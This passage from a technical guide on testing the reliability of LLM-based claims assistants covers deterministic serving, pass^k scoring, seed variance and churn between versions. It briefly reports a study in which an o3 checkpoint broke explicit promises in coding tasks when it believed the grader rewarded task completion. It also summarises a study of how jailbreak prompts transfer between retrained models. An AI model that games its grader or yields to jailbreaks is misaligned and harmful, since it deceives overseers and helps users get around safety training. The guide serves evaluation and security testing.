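The low figures also hold only under certain conditions. BlockLock guarantees the same output only while the batch size stays the same. CoRun wastes most of its computation when the server is quiet. With a single active request, it became slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the padding exceeded 64 places. Detent depends on a good forecast of traffic. In the worst case, long documents took 4.2 times as long with settings tuned for chat as with settings tuned for long documents. Still, Detent is the strongest evidence so far that all requests can be made repeatable at once with little overhead, since Xin and colleagues tested it in both serving programs, at several loads and on large models.

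A 34% slowdown hardly matters for testing. If the insurer's 2,500 runs take an hour on a standard server, it adds about 20 minutes. Deciding whether to use the deterministic mode in production as well is harder. If production runs in standard mode, a repeatable test shows only one of the answers that customers might get. The insurer would also need to measure success over repeated attempts, for example with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

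### Confirming that outputs repeat

A model's scores can still vary between runs in a deterministic mode. Qin and colleagues wrote a formal specification of repeatability, which requires any two runs with the same model, configuration, prompt and starting state of the sampler to produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both reach. They tested vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes against it. Three of the four configurations passed every comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, but all four failed in every category of test on Gemma3-4B. One vLLM configuration matched on 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and on none of 90 comparisons between ways of dividing a long prompt.

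vLLM's list of validated models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3, which makes these failures less surprising. A tester should look for the exact model on such a list and test it anyway. Qin and colleagues built a server, Vosti, to meet their specification, and its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved that it meets the specification, assuming the compiler and GPU behave as expected. It is slower than the standard servers and SGLang's deterministic mode.

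For a model that the insurer runs on its own machines, the procedure is as follows.

1. *Pin everything that affects the arithmetic or the prompt.* This includes the exact weights, the version of the serving program, the GPU type, the number of GPUs sharing the model, the number format, the prompt template and the sampling settings. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude changes of hardware, kernel version, number format and GPU count from CoRun's guarantee.
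2. *Freeze the surroundings.* If the assistant looks up policies, replay a stored copy of the result. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a test against a live database or clock is not the same experiment twice.
3. *Log the full text that reaches the model*, not just the claim, along with the output tokens, their probabilities and all the pinned settings. For an agent, Hydari and Iqbal add every tool call and result, retry, guardrail decision and change of state.
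4. *Repeat one request alone.* If the results differ, a kernel is at fault, as in the case that Qi and colleagues found.
5. *Repeat it in company.* LMSYS varies the batch size, mixes short and long prompts, and uses prompts that share an opening. In 50 trials, SGLang's standard mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs on one of these tests, and its deterministic mode gave one on all of them. The tester should also compare runs with and without stored work from earlier prompts.
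6. *Compare probabilities bit for bit, as well as the text.* Xin and colleagues do this for the first 16 output tokens in each of their 26 tests, which reveals numerical changes too small to alter a token.

The last step can save many runs. In the Feynman experiment, only 8 runs in 1,000 took the rarer path at the 103rd token. If the outputs had stopped there, a tester comparing the text of ten runs would have had about a 92% chance of seeing only the common version and wrongly concluding that the output was repeatable. The tester would have needed about 370 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the variation. Comparing the probabilities could reveal a difference within the first few runs.

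With a fixed seed, sampling at a temperature above 0 is repeatable as long as the model produces the same token scores each time. The server must tie the seed to the individual request, as SGLang's deterministic mode does, because otherwise the token drawn may depend on the request's position in the batch.

### Models on someone else's server

The insurer more likely rents its model through an API, where it controls neither the batch nor the kernels. Some providers offer a seed, but OpenAI's guide to its seed parameter, first published in 2023, described the outputs as only "mostly deterministic". OpenAI's responses could also include a system fingerprint, which identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration that produced the output. A tester can use a changed fingerprint to detect a change on the server. But Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure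 cloud, warns that responses can vary even when both the seed and the fingerprint match, and that longer outputs tend to vary more.

The tester should still pin what the provider allows, usually a dated snapshot instead of a name that always points to the latest version. Providers eventually retire these snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records a notice of 20 July 2026 that several audio, realtime and transcription models would be removed on 20 January 2027. An insurer that may have to reproduce a decision years afterwards can't rely on a provider to keep the model available, so it should either keep complete logs or run an open-weight model whose files it can store.

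A provider may also update a model without renaming it, so the insurer can run a fixed set of claims every day and compare the answers with a stored run. In the earlier example, two runs of 500 claims on the same day disagreed on 10. If 13 answers differed from the stored run a week later, the increase would be ordinary noise. By a rough calculation, the count has to reach about 21 before the difference from 10 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A daily check will sometimes reach that threshold by chance, so the tester should rerun it before blaming the provider. Repeating each claim several times and comparing the shares of each answer would detect smaller changes, but would cost proportionately more.

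### The value of an exact repeat

Exact repetition is most useful for debugging. If a customer complains about a rejected claim, the insurer can reproduce the rejection, then change one part of the input at a time until it finds the cause. On a standard server, the rejection might not recur on the second run because the server was less busy.

A deterministic server also makes it easier to compare versions. Suppose 12 of the 500 answers change after you switch to a new prompt. If 10 answers change between runs even with the same prompt, the 12 changes are almost no evidence that the new prompt had an effect. On a deterministic server, the new prompt caused all 12. Some of them may still be unimportant, because a new prompt shifts every score slightly and can flip near-ties.

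Repeatable answers are no more likely to be right. In the maths test, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.6% in SGLang's deterministic mode and between 93.7% and 94.0% in standard mode, a difference well within what chance would produce. Detent could also produce different texts for the same problem under two settings. Each text was perfectly repeatable, and there was no basis for calling either one the model's true output.

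A deterministic server can hide a model's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Suppose "pay" and "refer" are almost tied for some claim. On a standard server, repeated runs may give both answers, which shows the tester that the case is borderline. A deterministic server gives "pay" every time for the same input, even if adding a comma would change the answer to "refer". The insurer can find such cases by logging the gap between the scores of the top two answers, and can send a claim to a person when the gap is small.

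## Scoring a model on repeated attempts

Running each claim several times can reveal borderline cases, but the tester then has to combine the passes and failures into a score.

There are two common scores. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. To estimate either score for one item, the tester makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c:

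pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so it counts the groups of k attempts that the tester could pick from the n. Pass@k is the share of these groups with at least one success, and pass^k is the share with no failures.

Suppose the assistant decides a claim correctly in 9 of 10 runs, and k is 4. The ten runs contain 210 possible groups of four. Only one run failed, so every group contains a success and pass@4 is 1. Of these groups, 126 exclude the failed run, so pass^4 is 126 ÷ 210 = 0.6. Raising 0.9 to the fourth power gives 0.656. This shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky count of successes raises the fourth power by more than an unlucky count lowers it.

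Pass@k suits tasks where a check can filter out bad attempts. If a model writes the insurer's payout function ten times, unit tests can pick out a version that works, but no such test can pick the right decision from ten conflicting answers to a new claim. Pass^k suits tasks that recur many times or where a single failure does serious harm. If the claims assistant decides each claim once and all mistakes cost about the same, its accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) is the better score, because the expected cost of its mistakes depends only on that. Pass^k is still useful for testing, because it shows how far a passed test predicts the next run.

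### Why the average is not enough

To score a whole test set, the tester calculates pass^k for each item and then averages. The result depends on how the errors are spread across the items. For example, two assistants can both be right 90% of the time but score differently. If the first has a 90% chance of being right on each claim, its pass^4 is 66% and its pass@4 is 99.99%. If the second is always right on nine claims in ten and always wrong on the tenth, both its scores are 90%.

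The second assistant's errors are clustered: a failure on one attempt makes failure on another attempt at the same item more likely. Clustered errors raise pass^k and lower pass@k. They are also easier to manage, because the insurer can find out which kinds of claim the second assistant gets wrong and send those to a person, but it can't predict which claims the first will get wrong.

### Humanity's First Exam

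In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that scores models on whether they answer easy questions correctly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Humanity's First Exam*. The benchmark has 544 prompts covering 20 elementary skills, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

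The researchers wrote new seeds and kept those that met three conditions. A seed had to test a single skill. At least one of five models released before the summer of 2026 had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The seed also had to be simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail. The researchers kept 321 seeds, and the finished exam uses fewer than half of them.

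Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, the at-least-once score. On family pass^4, the every-time score, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Under family pass^4, a model must answer each of a family's four prompts correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The metric combines repeatability (the same prompt again) with consistency (a related prompt). The published scores rule out a looser reading in which a model answers each prompt only once. With only four answers per family, a model that gets 96% of single answers right could have an error in at most 16% of families, but Gemini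 4 Carbon, one of the top five models, failed 19.5%.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right 70% of the time (0.978 to the sixteenth power). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors were strongly clustered. Getting all 16 right was about as hard as getting three or four independent answers right. A tester who knew only the single-attempt score would have underestimated the model's every-time score, and one who knew only the at-least-once score would have missed the failures completely.

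Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, including 31% from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. This is partly because 79 of the 136 families include an image, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Extra reasoning before answering helped much less with visual tasks than with text. These results are therefore more worrying for an insurer whose assistant examines photographs of damage than for one whose assistant reads only text.

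The researchers chose the seeds because models had failed them, so the exam shows that such questions exist and that people can write hundreds of variations of them, but not how often an ordinary user will ask one. A prompt could still qualify if models usually answered it correctly. If all five models are right 97% of the time, there is a 46% chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts, which is enough. The selection may also have slightly favoured OpenAI's newer models, because models from the same developer tend to share errors, and two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI.

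The comparison with people is also weaker than the exam's name suggests. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8%. People might also make mistakes if they had to answer 16 times.

In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) adds that scores change with the amount of reasoning a model does, and that results on easy questions are weak evidence of how it will handle messy research questions or long coding tasks. Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single-turn questions so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness. Testing longer work requires a different kind of exam.

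### Agents that repeat whole tasks

Suppose a claims agent has to look up a policy, question the customer, check the cover and record a payment. If each step succeeded 97% of the time and errors were independent, the agent would complete a 23-step task just under half the time. But the steps probably aren't independent, and an agent can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, so testers get better evidence by repeating the whole task than by calculating from the success rate of each step.

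In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle. The agent talks to the customer, uses tools to read and change a shop's database, and has to follow a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the one the task requires. The conversation can vary between runs as long as the result is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers this a good setting for reliability tests because the agent must follow explicit rules, such as refund policies. But an agent might break the policy and still produce the correct database. Yao and colleagues note that it might, for example, process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

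When the benchmark came out in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%. *SEATauBench* (2026) describes later versions that added new tasks, including banking and voice conversations in τ³-bench. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now lists the τ³ banking test and the τ² telecom test as legacy evaluations in its methods description, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

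*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark in the same style that includes car insurance. It has 507 business tasks in five fields, and each model attempted every task 20 times. A program checked the final database for missing, wrong and extra changes. The last column below divides pass^20 by pass@1, a measure of steadiness that SEATauBench uses. An agent that succeeded either always or never on each task would score 1.

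| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass^20 ÷ pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts at nearly half of the tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only 0.03% of them, so it has a large set of tasks that it handles dependably. Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent. It succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks, but every time on only 11%. The two models' single-attempt scores differ by 15 points, and their every-time scores differ by 37.

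Car insurance was the hardest of the five fields. The 14 models that Li and colleagues had not trained themselves averaged 33% on it, compared with 59% on retail. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 66%. These figures probably overstate the agents' ability, because the simulated customers were always cooperative and never changed their minds. The customers' wording also varied between attempts, so the drop from pass@1 to pass^20 may reflect sensitivity to wording as well as randomness in the agent.

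Other studies of agents have also found clustered errors. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 50 tasks five times each. Single runs passed 19.3% of the time, and 13.8% of five-run sequences passed on every run. If errors were independent, only about 0.03% would have. Even so, of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. Many successes did not recur, but neither did many failures, so the average score over all tasks barely changed.

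In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, agents made three attempts at each task. On one type of task, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right. The failures recurred across attempts, so retrying does not help with them.

None of this shows how agents perform on very long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that τ-bench tasks take only minutes, and measures how pass^k falls as tasks get longer.

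### How many items and how many repeats

Any test score is an estimate from a sample of the items that the tester could have used. The standard error is the typical size of the difference between the score and the true accuracy. For N independent items, each run once, and an accuracy of p, it is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

With 500 claims and 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.09 ÷ 500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of 90%, from 87.4% to 92.6%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many claims.

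A second run of the same claim mostly repeats what the first run showed, so it would be a mistake to run the 500 claims ten times each and put 5,000 into the formula. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 507 tasks, 20 times each. Treating the 10,140 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 0.47 points. They calculated it across tasks and got 1.91, about what 610 independent attempts would give. A single attempt at each task would have given about 2.1, so the 19 extra attempts per task added little precision.

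When every item gets r runs, the formula becomes

√((B + W ÷ r) ÷ N)

B is the variance between items, which arises because some claims are harder than others. W is the average variance within an item, which arises because the same claim can get different results on different runs. Repeats reduce only W. In the insurer's test, two runs disagreed on 2% of claims. If one answer was right and the other wrong in each disagreement, W is half of 2%, or 0.01. At 90% accuracy, B and W add up to 0.09, so B is 0.08.

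| Claims | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.34 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.27 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.42 |

The standard error cannot fall below 1.26 points, however many times the tester repeats the 500 claims. The tester still needs repeats to estimate pass^k and to find the claims on which the assistant is erratic. The following procedure does both.

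1. *Choose the score.* Use pass@1 for the overall error rate, pass@k if something will check the attempts, and pass^k if the system must succeed every time. Set k to match the use, such as the number of times a task will recur in a week.
2. *Choose the margin of error, and from it the number of items.* At 90% accuracy, a margin of one point either way takes about 3,460 claims. At ten minutes each, a claims handler would need more than 14 weeks to decide them, so the insurer may prefer a wider margin.
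3. *Run a pilot.* Run perhaps 50 claims ten times each to estimate B and W. If W is small, spend the remaining effort on new claims. If it is large, or if labelling a claim costs much more than running it, a few repeats are worthwhile.
4. *For pass^k, make at least k attempts at each item*, and preferably more. With exactly k attempts, each item can score only 0 or 1. Humanity's First Exam uses six attempts per prompt for k = 4. Even 20 successes out of 20 don't show that an item never fails.
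5. *Keep the attempts separate.* Li and colleagues reset the database before each attempt, so that one attempt can't affect the next. The tester should also use the same sampling settings as in production. With a fixed seed on a deterministic server, ten runs would be ten copies of one result.
6. *Calculate the uncertainty by item.* One method, the bootstrap, draws items at random from the test set, allowing the same item more than once, until the new set is as large as the original. The tester recalculates the score on many such sets and sees how much it varies. All attempts at an item must stay together, as they do in Li and colleagues' analysis. If items come in families, whole families must stay together.

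Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts, but its every-time score is calculated from 136 families of prompts. For a score of 92.4%, the standard error could be as large as 2.3 points, so a lead of two or three points over the next model on a leaderboard may be due to chance.

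## Whether test results survive retraining

A test score describes one set of weights, so the results still apply if the insurer deploys exactly the model it tested. If the insurer trains the assistant further on a year of new claims, or the provider replaces the underlying model, the new weights come from a different training run and the results may no longer apply. Even a second run on the same data would have produced a different model.

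### Why two training runs differ

Two training runs on the same data can differ because of the seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, and because of rounding in GPU arithmetic.

In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier five times under each of several conditions. Accuracy was close to 91.7% in every condition. They measured churn, the share of test images on which two of the trained models gave different answers. On CPUs, churn was 8.0% when the runs shared neither the order of the examples nor the starting weights, 7.9% when they shared only the order, 5.7% when they shared only the starting weights, and zero when they shared both. On GPUs, runs that shared both still had 3.7% churn.

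The GPU differences begin as rounding errors, but they grow because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this growth in a language model with one billion weights. They began several runs from identical weights, with the same seed and code. After one step, the runs' weights differed by about 2.5 parts in a million, and after 100 steps by about 2%. By the end of two full runs, the weights were 93.5% as far apart as those of runs with different seeds. These runs did not use the deterministic settings that some training software offers. Without such settings, nobody can recreate the model later from a recorded seed, so the insurer has to keep the weights.

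### Equally good models that differ elsewhere

Different weights would do no harm if the models behaved alike, but equal accuracy does not guarantee that. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of replacing a classifier that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 91% of the time. With these accuracies, the new classifier at best fixes 1% of cases and changes nothing else, so churn, the share of predictions that change, is 1%. At worst, it fixes all of the old one's errors (10%) and makes new ones on a different 9%, so churn is 19%.

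In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the standard test was about 75.9% and varied by only about 0.1 points, but scores on stress tests such as distorted photographs varied much more. The standard test gives no reason to prefer one of these models, so the seed determines which one the developer gets. The researchers found similar problems in medical models.

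If hardly any of the insurer's past claims involve floods, two retrained assistants could both score 90% on the past claims and still treat flood claims quite differently after a wet winter. A tester who suspects this should write new flood claims for the test, because drawing more past claims at random would add very few.

Some models learn to do what their developers intend, while others learn to do whatever the grader (the automated process that scores them) rewards. The two kinds act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. They used checkpoints (weights saved partway through training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.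 In a coding task, a late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

### 150 models and the jailbreaks that work on them

Security tests are expensive, so it matters whether their results carry over to a retrained model. Chang and colleagues asked whether two models with the same pretraining data and safety training would fail on the same jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model complies with a request it should refuse.

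The study used a nested-seed design, which repeats the later stage of training several times for each run of the earlier stage. It started with 25 data recipes, each a collection of text with its own filtering and mixing. For each recipe, it took three base models pretrained with different seeds and post-trained each one twice, giving 150 models (25 × 3 × 2), all with 1B parameters. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

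The researchers sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and another model judged whether each response was a refusal. They then calculated how often each prompt worked on each model, and how strongly these success rates correlated between every pair of models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per prompt.

| What two models share | Correlation | A prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model does so on the other | A lead of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates is reversed |
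|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the drop in correlation comes from changing the pretraining run, and also changing the data adds little. This order held in all 25 recipes. The last column covers attack templates, which are reusable wordings that can carry different requests. The best of 91 templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the recipe. A developer who ranked attacks on one model and strengthened its successor against the top one would therefore often have picked the wrong attack.

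The overall rate at which jailbreaks work depends more on the data. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain (the 95% interval for the recipe runs from 12% to 70%), but the pretraining run clearly matters here too. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons put the recipes in the opposite order to their six-model averages.

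Models built on the same pretraining run might agree because they share a seed. To test this, the researchers pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed. Models built on different runs from the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly higher than the 0.814 for models whose runs used the same data but different seeds. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, had no detectable effect. The close agreement therefore comes from sharing the finished base model, which fits the finding that runs from the same seed diverge widely.

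The automated judge put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but a check of its labels lowered this to 28%. The comparison between pairs of models is more reliable, because the researchers also labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand and found a gap in the same direction.

Old security tests are still useful despite these results. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on another model trained with the same recipe. Replaying old attacks on a new model will find many of its weaknesses, but testers also need to search for new ones.

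The study's main limitation is that its largest models had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Chang and colleagues compared three sizes on one recipe and found that models sharing a pretraining run correlated more strongly than models sharing only the recipe. The difference was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These results cannot establish whether the difference would persist in a model hundreds of times larger. The base models also came from a single family. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples, so the 0.984 figure probably overstates how much carries over when a provider post-trains the same base model on new data.

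### Noise in fine-tuning

Changing the post-training seed made little difference to which jailbreaks worked, but the overall score from one run of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) can still be misleading. The correlation between two models' results does not measure differences in their overall compliance rates. If the second model complied ten percentage points more often than the first on every prompt, the correlation would still be 1.

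In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and then gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply more often in every case, but how much more depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the same model and data produced scores of 73% and 82% with different seeds. Sampling probably accounts for part of that gap, because scores also varied when the researchers tested one unchanged model five times.

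The problem also affects accuracy, and it occurs in larger models too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point range was larger than any difference they had been attributing to better data or a better training schedule. The usual margin of error for a test of that size is 3.4 points either way, but it covers only the choice of questions, not the variation between training runs.

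They also calculated how many seeds a fair comparison needs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, then the number of runs of each method needed to detect a true difference of Δ is about

2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ)²

If σ is 4.4 points, a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point difference at the 5% significance level requires about 11 runs of each method. A 3.2-point difference requires about 40 of each. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

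Some properties varied much less: all three models reasoned in Greek and at similar length. The low-scoring model failed to put its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of its low score. Because some properties vary more than others, a tester should measure the noise in each one separately.

Even three random seeds can be too few to compare training methods reliably. *LocusRL* (2026) compared two methods for training Connect Four players, and over three seeds one method's win rate was 5.6 percentage points lower than the other's. A single seed accounted for the whole difference. Over seven more seeds, the difference ranged from 17 points in favor of one method to 17 points in favor of the other and averaged close to zero.

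### What to run on a given budget

The tester first has to decide whether the question is about one model or about a way of training. If the insurer is deciding whether to deploy a finished model, variation between training seeds is irrelevant, and the earlier formula for the standard error is enough. If it wants to know whether this year's training data is better than last year's, it also has to account for that variation.

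*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates the sources of variation in experiments with simulated agents, and the same model works for claims. With S training runs, N claims and r attempts at each claim, the standard error of the average score is

√(A ÷ S + B₁ ÷ N + B₂ ÷ (S × N) + W ÷ (S × N × r))

A is the variance between training runs. B₁ arises because some claims are hard for every run, and B₂ because some claims are hard for one run and easy for another. B₁ and B₂ together make up B in the earlier formula. W is again the variance between attempts at the same claim.

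Suppose the insurer's training runs differ with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run and 500 claims, the standard error is 2.4 points. Testing that run on 5,000 claims lowers it only to 2.0, because extra claims don't reduce A. Testing three runs on the original 500 claims lowers it to 1.7 or less.

How much of this a team can do depends on its budget.

- *Several full runs.* Pretrain at least three base models with different seeds, post-train each at least twice, and test all six on the same prompts. Comparing models that share a base with models that don't shows which stage of training causes the differences. At 1B parameters, Chang and colleagues needed about 745 hours of GPU time for each pretraining run and 30 for each post-training run, so six models would take about 2,400 hours. This leaves other data and other model sizes untested, and gives only a rough estimate of the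 spread between runs.
- *Several post-training runs.* Keep one base model and repeat the fine-tuning with three to five seeds, before comparing any methods. At the 1B costs, each repeat takes a twenty-fifth of the time of a pretraining run. Report every score, since an average would have hidden the 68.7 in the Greek experiment. This leaves untested what would happen with a new base model, which made the largest difference to jailbreaks. When the base model changes, the security tests need to start again.
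- *Only the old and new versions.* Run both on the same cases and count the changes in each direction. This is all that most customers of a hosted model can do. It shows what changed, but not whether the cause was the provider's new training method or the chance effects of one run, and it says nothing about the next update.

### Comparing two versions on 500 claims

Suppose the insurer has an old and a new version of the assistant, and a claims handler has decided 500 test claims. The counts are invented.

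| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 430 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 42 |

Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87.6%, a net loss of 2.4 points. But 28 claims, or 5.6%, have flipped between right and wrong.

To decide whether the loss could be due to chance, the tester can ignore the 472 claims that both versions got right or both got wrong, because they don't favour either version. If the versions were equally good, each of the 28 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 8 or fewer heads in 28 tosses is 1.8%. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.036, so the loss is significant at the usual 5% level. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test.

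If the tester had treated the two accuracy figures as coming from separate samples of 500, p would have been about 0.23, and the loss would have looked like noise. The paired test is more sensitive because it compares both versions on the same claims, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

Some of the 28 flips may be failures of repeatability, so the tester should rerun the flipped claims several times on both versions, or run the comparison on a deterministic server. The p-value also applies only to these two sets of weights. If the insurer trained the new version itself, it could retrain it with another seed and might get a better model from the same data.

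Researchers call the 20 newly wrong claims negative flips and report the rate in two ways. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides by all the cases, which gives 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 4.4%. Churn also includes claims that moved from one wrong answer to another, such as from "pay" to "refer" when the right answer was "reject". If 4 of the 42 claims that both versions got wrong did this, churn would be 32 ÷ 500, or 6.4%.

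### Why newly wrong answers matter

Suppose the new version had also corrected the old version's errors on 20 claims. Accuracy would still be 90%, so a dashboard that tracked only the average would show no change, even though the results for 8% of the claims would have changed between right and wrong.

The 20 new errors would still cause trouble, because people and procedures have adapted to the old ones. If the old version often wrongly rejected claims for storm-damaged fences, the insurer's staff have probably learned to check those claims, but they have no reason to check claims for burst pipes, which the old version handled well. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users form an idea of what a model can do, and that even a change from one wrong answer to another can disrupt the ways they cope with its errors. Customers notice changes too. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*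 (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender whose more accurate new model refuses people whom the old one would have approved.

Churn also makes improvements harder to confirm. In Cormier and colleagues' example, if the new classifier only fixes errors, a tester can confirm that it is better by labelling 10 of the cases where it disagrees with the old one. At 19% churn, the tester would have to label almost 1,000.

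A team can find some of the unstable cases before an update. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained several models of nearly equal accuracy on the same data and noted the cases where the models' predictions differed. These often included most of the cases whose predictions later flipped when the training data changed. The insurer could fine-tune its assistant five times and send the claims on which the five versions differ to a person.

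Predicting the flips from the outputs of a finished model is harder. Sheng and Lu studied real updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, the new model's low confidence was the best warning sign. On harder maths and code, comparing the two versions' probabilities for the same text more often improved the prediction. No signal worked best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single signal.

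### Reducing churn, and the price

Fixing the random seed is the easiest measure, but it helps little when a model is trained on GPUs and not at all when the training data has changed enough to change the model. Stronger methods keep the new model close to the old one.

The most common way to reduce churn is distillation, which trains the new model to match the old model's probabilities. Jiang, Cotter and Rostamizadeh (2022), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, proved that this is equivalent to training with an explicit limit on churn. The new model may also copy the old one's mistakes, so Cormier and colleagues' earlier method kept the old model's influence mainly to the examples it had got right. Even so, they often found a trade-off, because strengthening that influence reduced churn but could also block good changes.

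Echterhoff and colleagues adapted distillation to language models by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the new model. Training pulls the adapted model towards the old version's probabilities where it predicts the wrong next token, and towards the new version's where it predicts the right one. This cut negative flips by up to 40% when they updated Llama 1 to Llama 2. At that rate, the insurer would still have 12 of its 20 newly wrong claims, and it would have to train another adapter for every task at every update.

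Averaging the outputs of several models also reduces churn, because the chance effects of their training runs partly cancel out, but the insurer would have to run every model on every claim. Bhojanapalli and colleagues avoid this by training two models side by side, with a penalty when they disagree, and keeping only one. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

All these methods require access to the training process, so a customer of a hosted model can only choose which answers to use. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest cases back to the old model, which requires keeping both versions available. *ReFrain*, a method in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), needs only one answering model. It withholds doubtful answers, using a threshold chosen to limit how many correct ones it loses. The claims assistant can already abstain by answering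 "refer".

For a few weeks after an update, the insurer could also run both versions on every claim and have a person decide whenever the versions disagree. In the test of 500 claims, this would catch all 20 newly wrong answers. It would double the running costs, and the 32 disagreements, at ten minutes each, would take a claims handler a little over five hours. It would miss the 38 claims on which both versions gave the same wrong answer, and it would be impossible once the provider retired the old version.

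## Measuring how much of a network the tests have exercised

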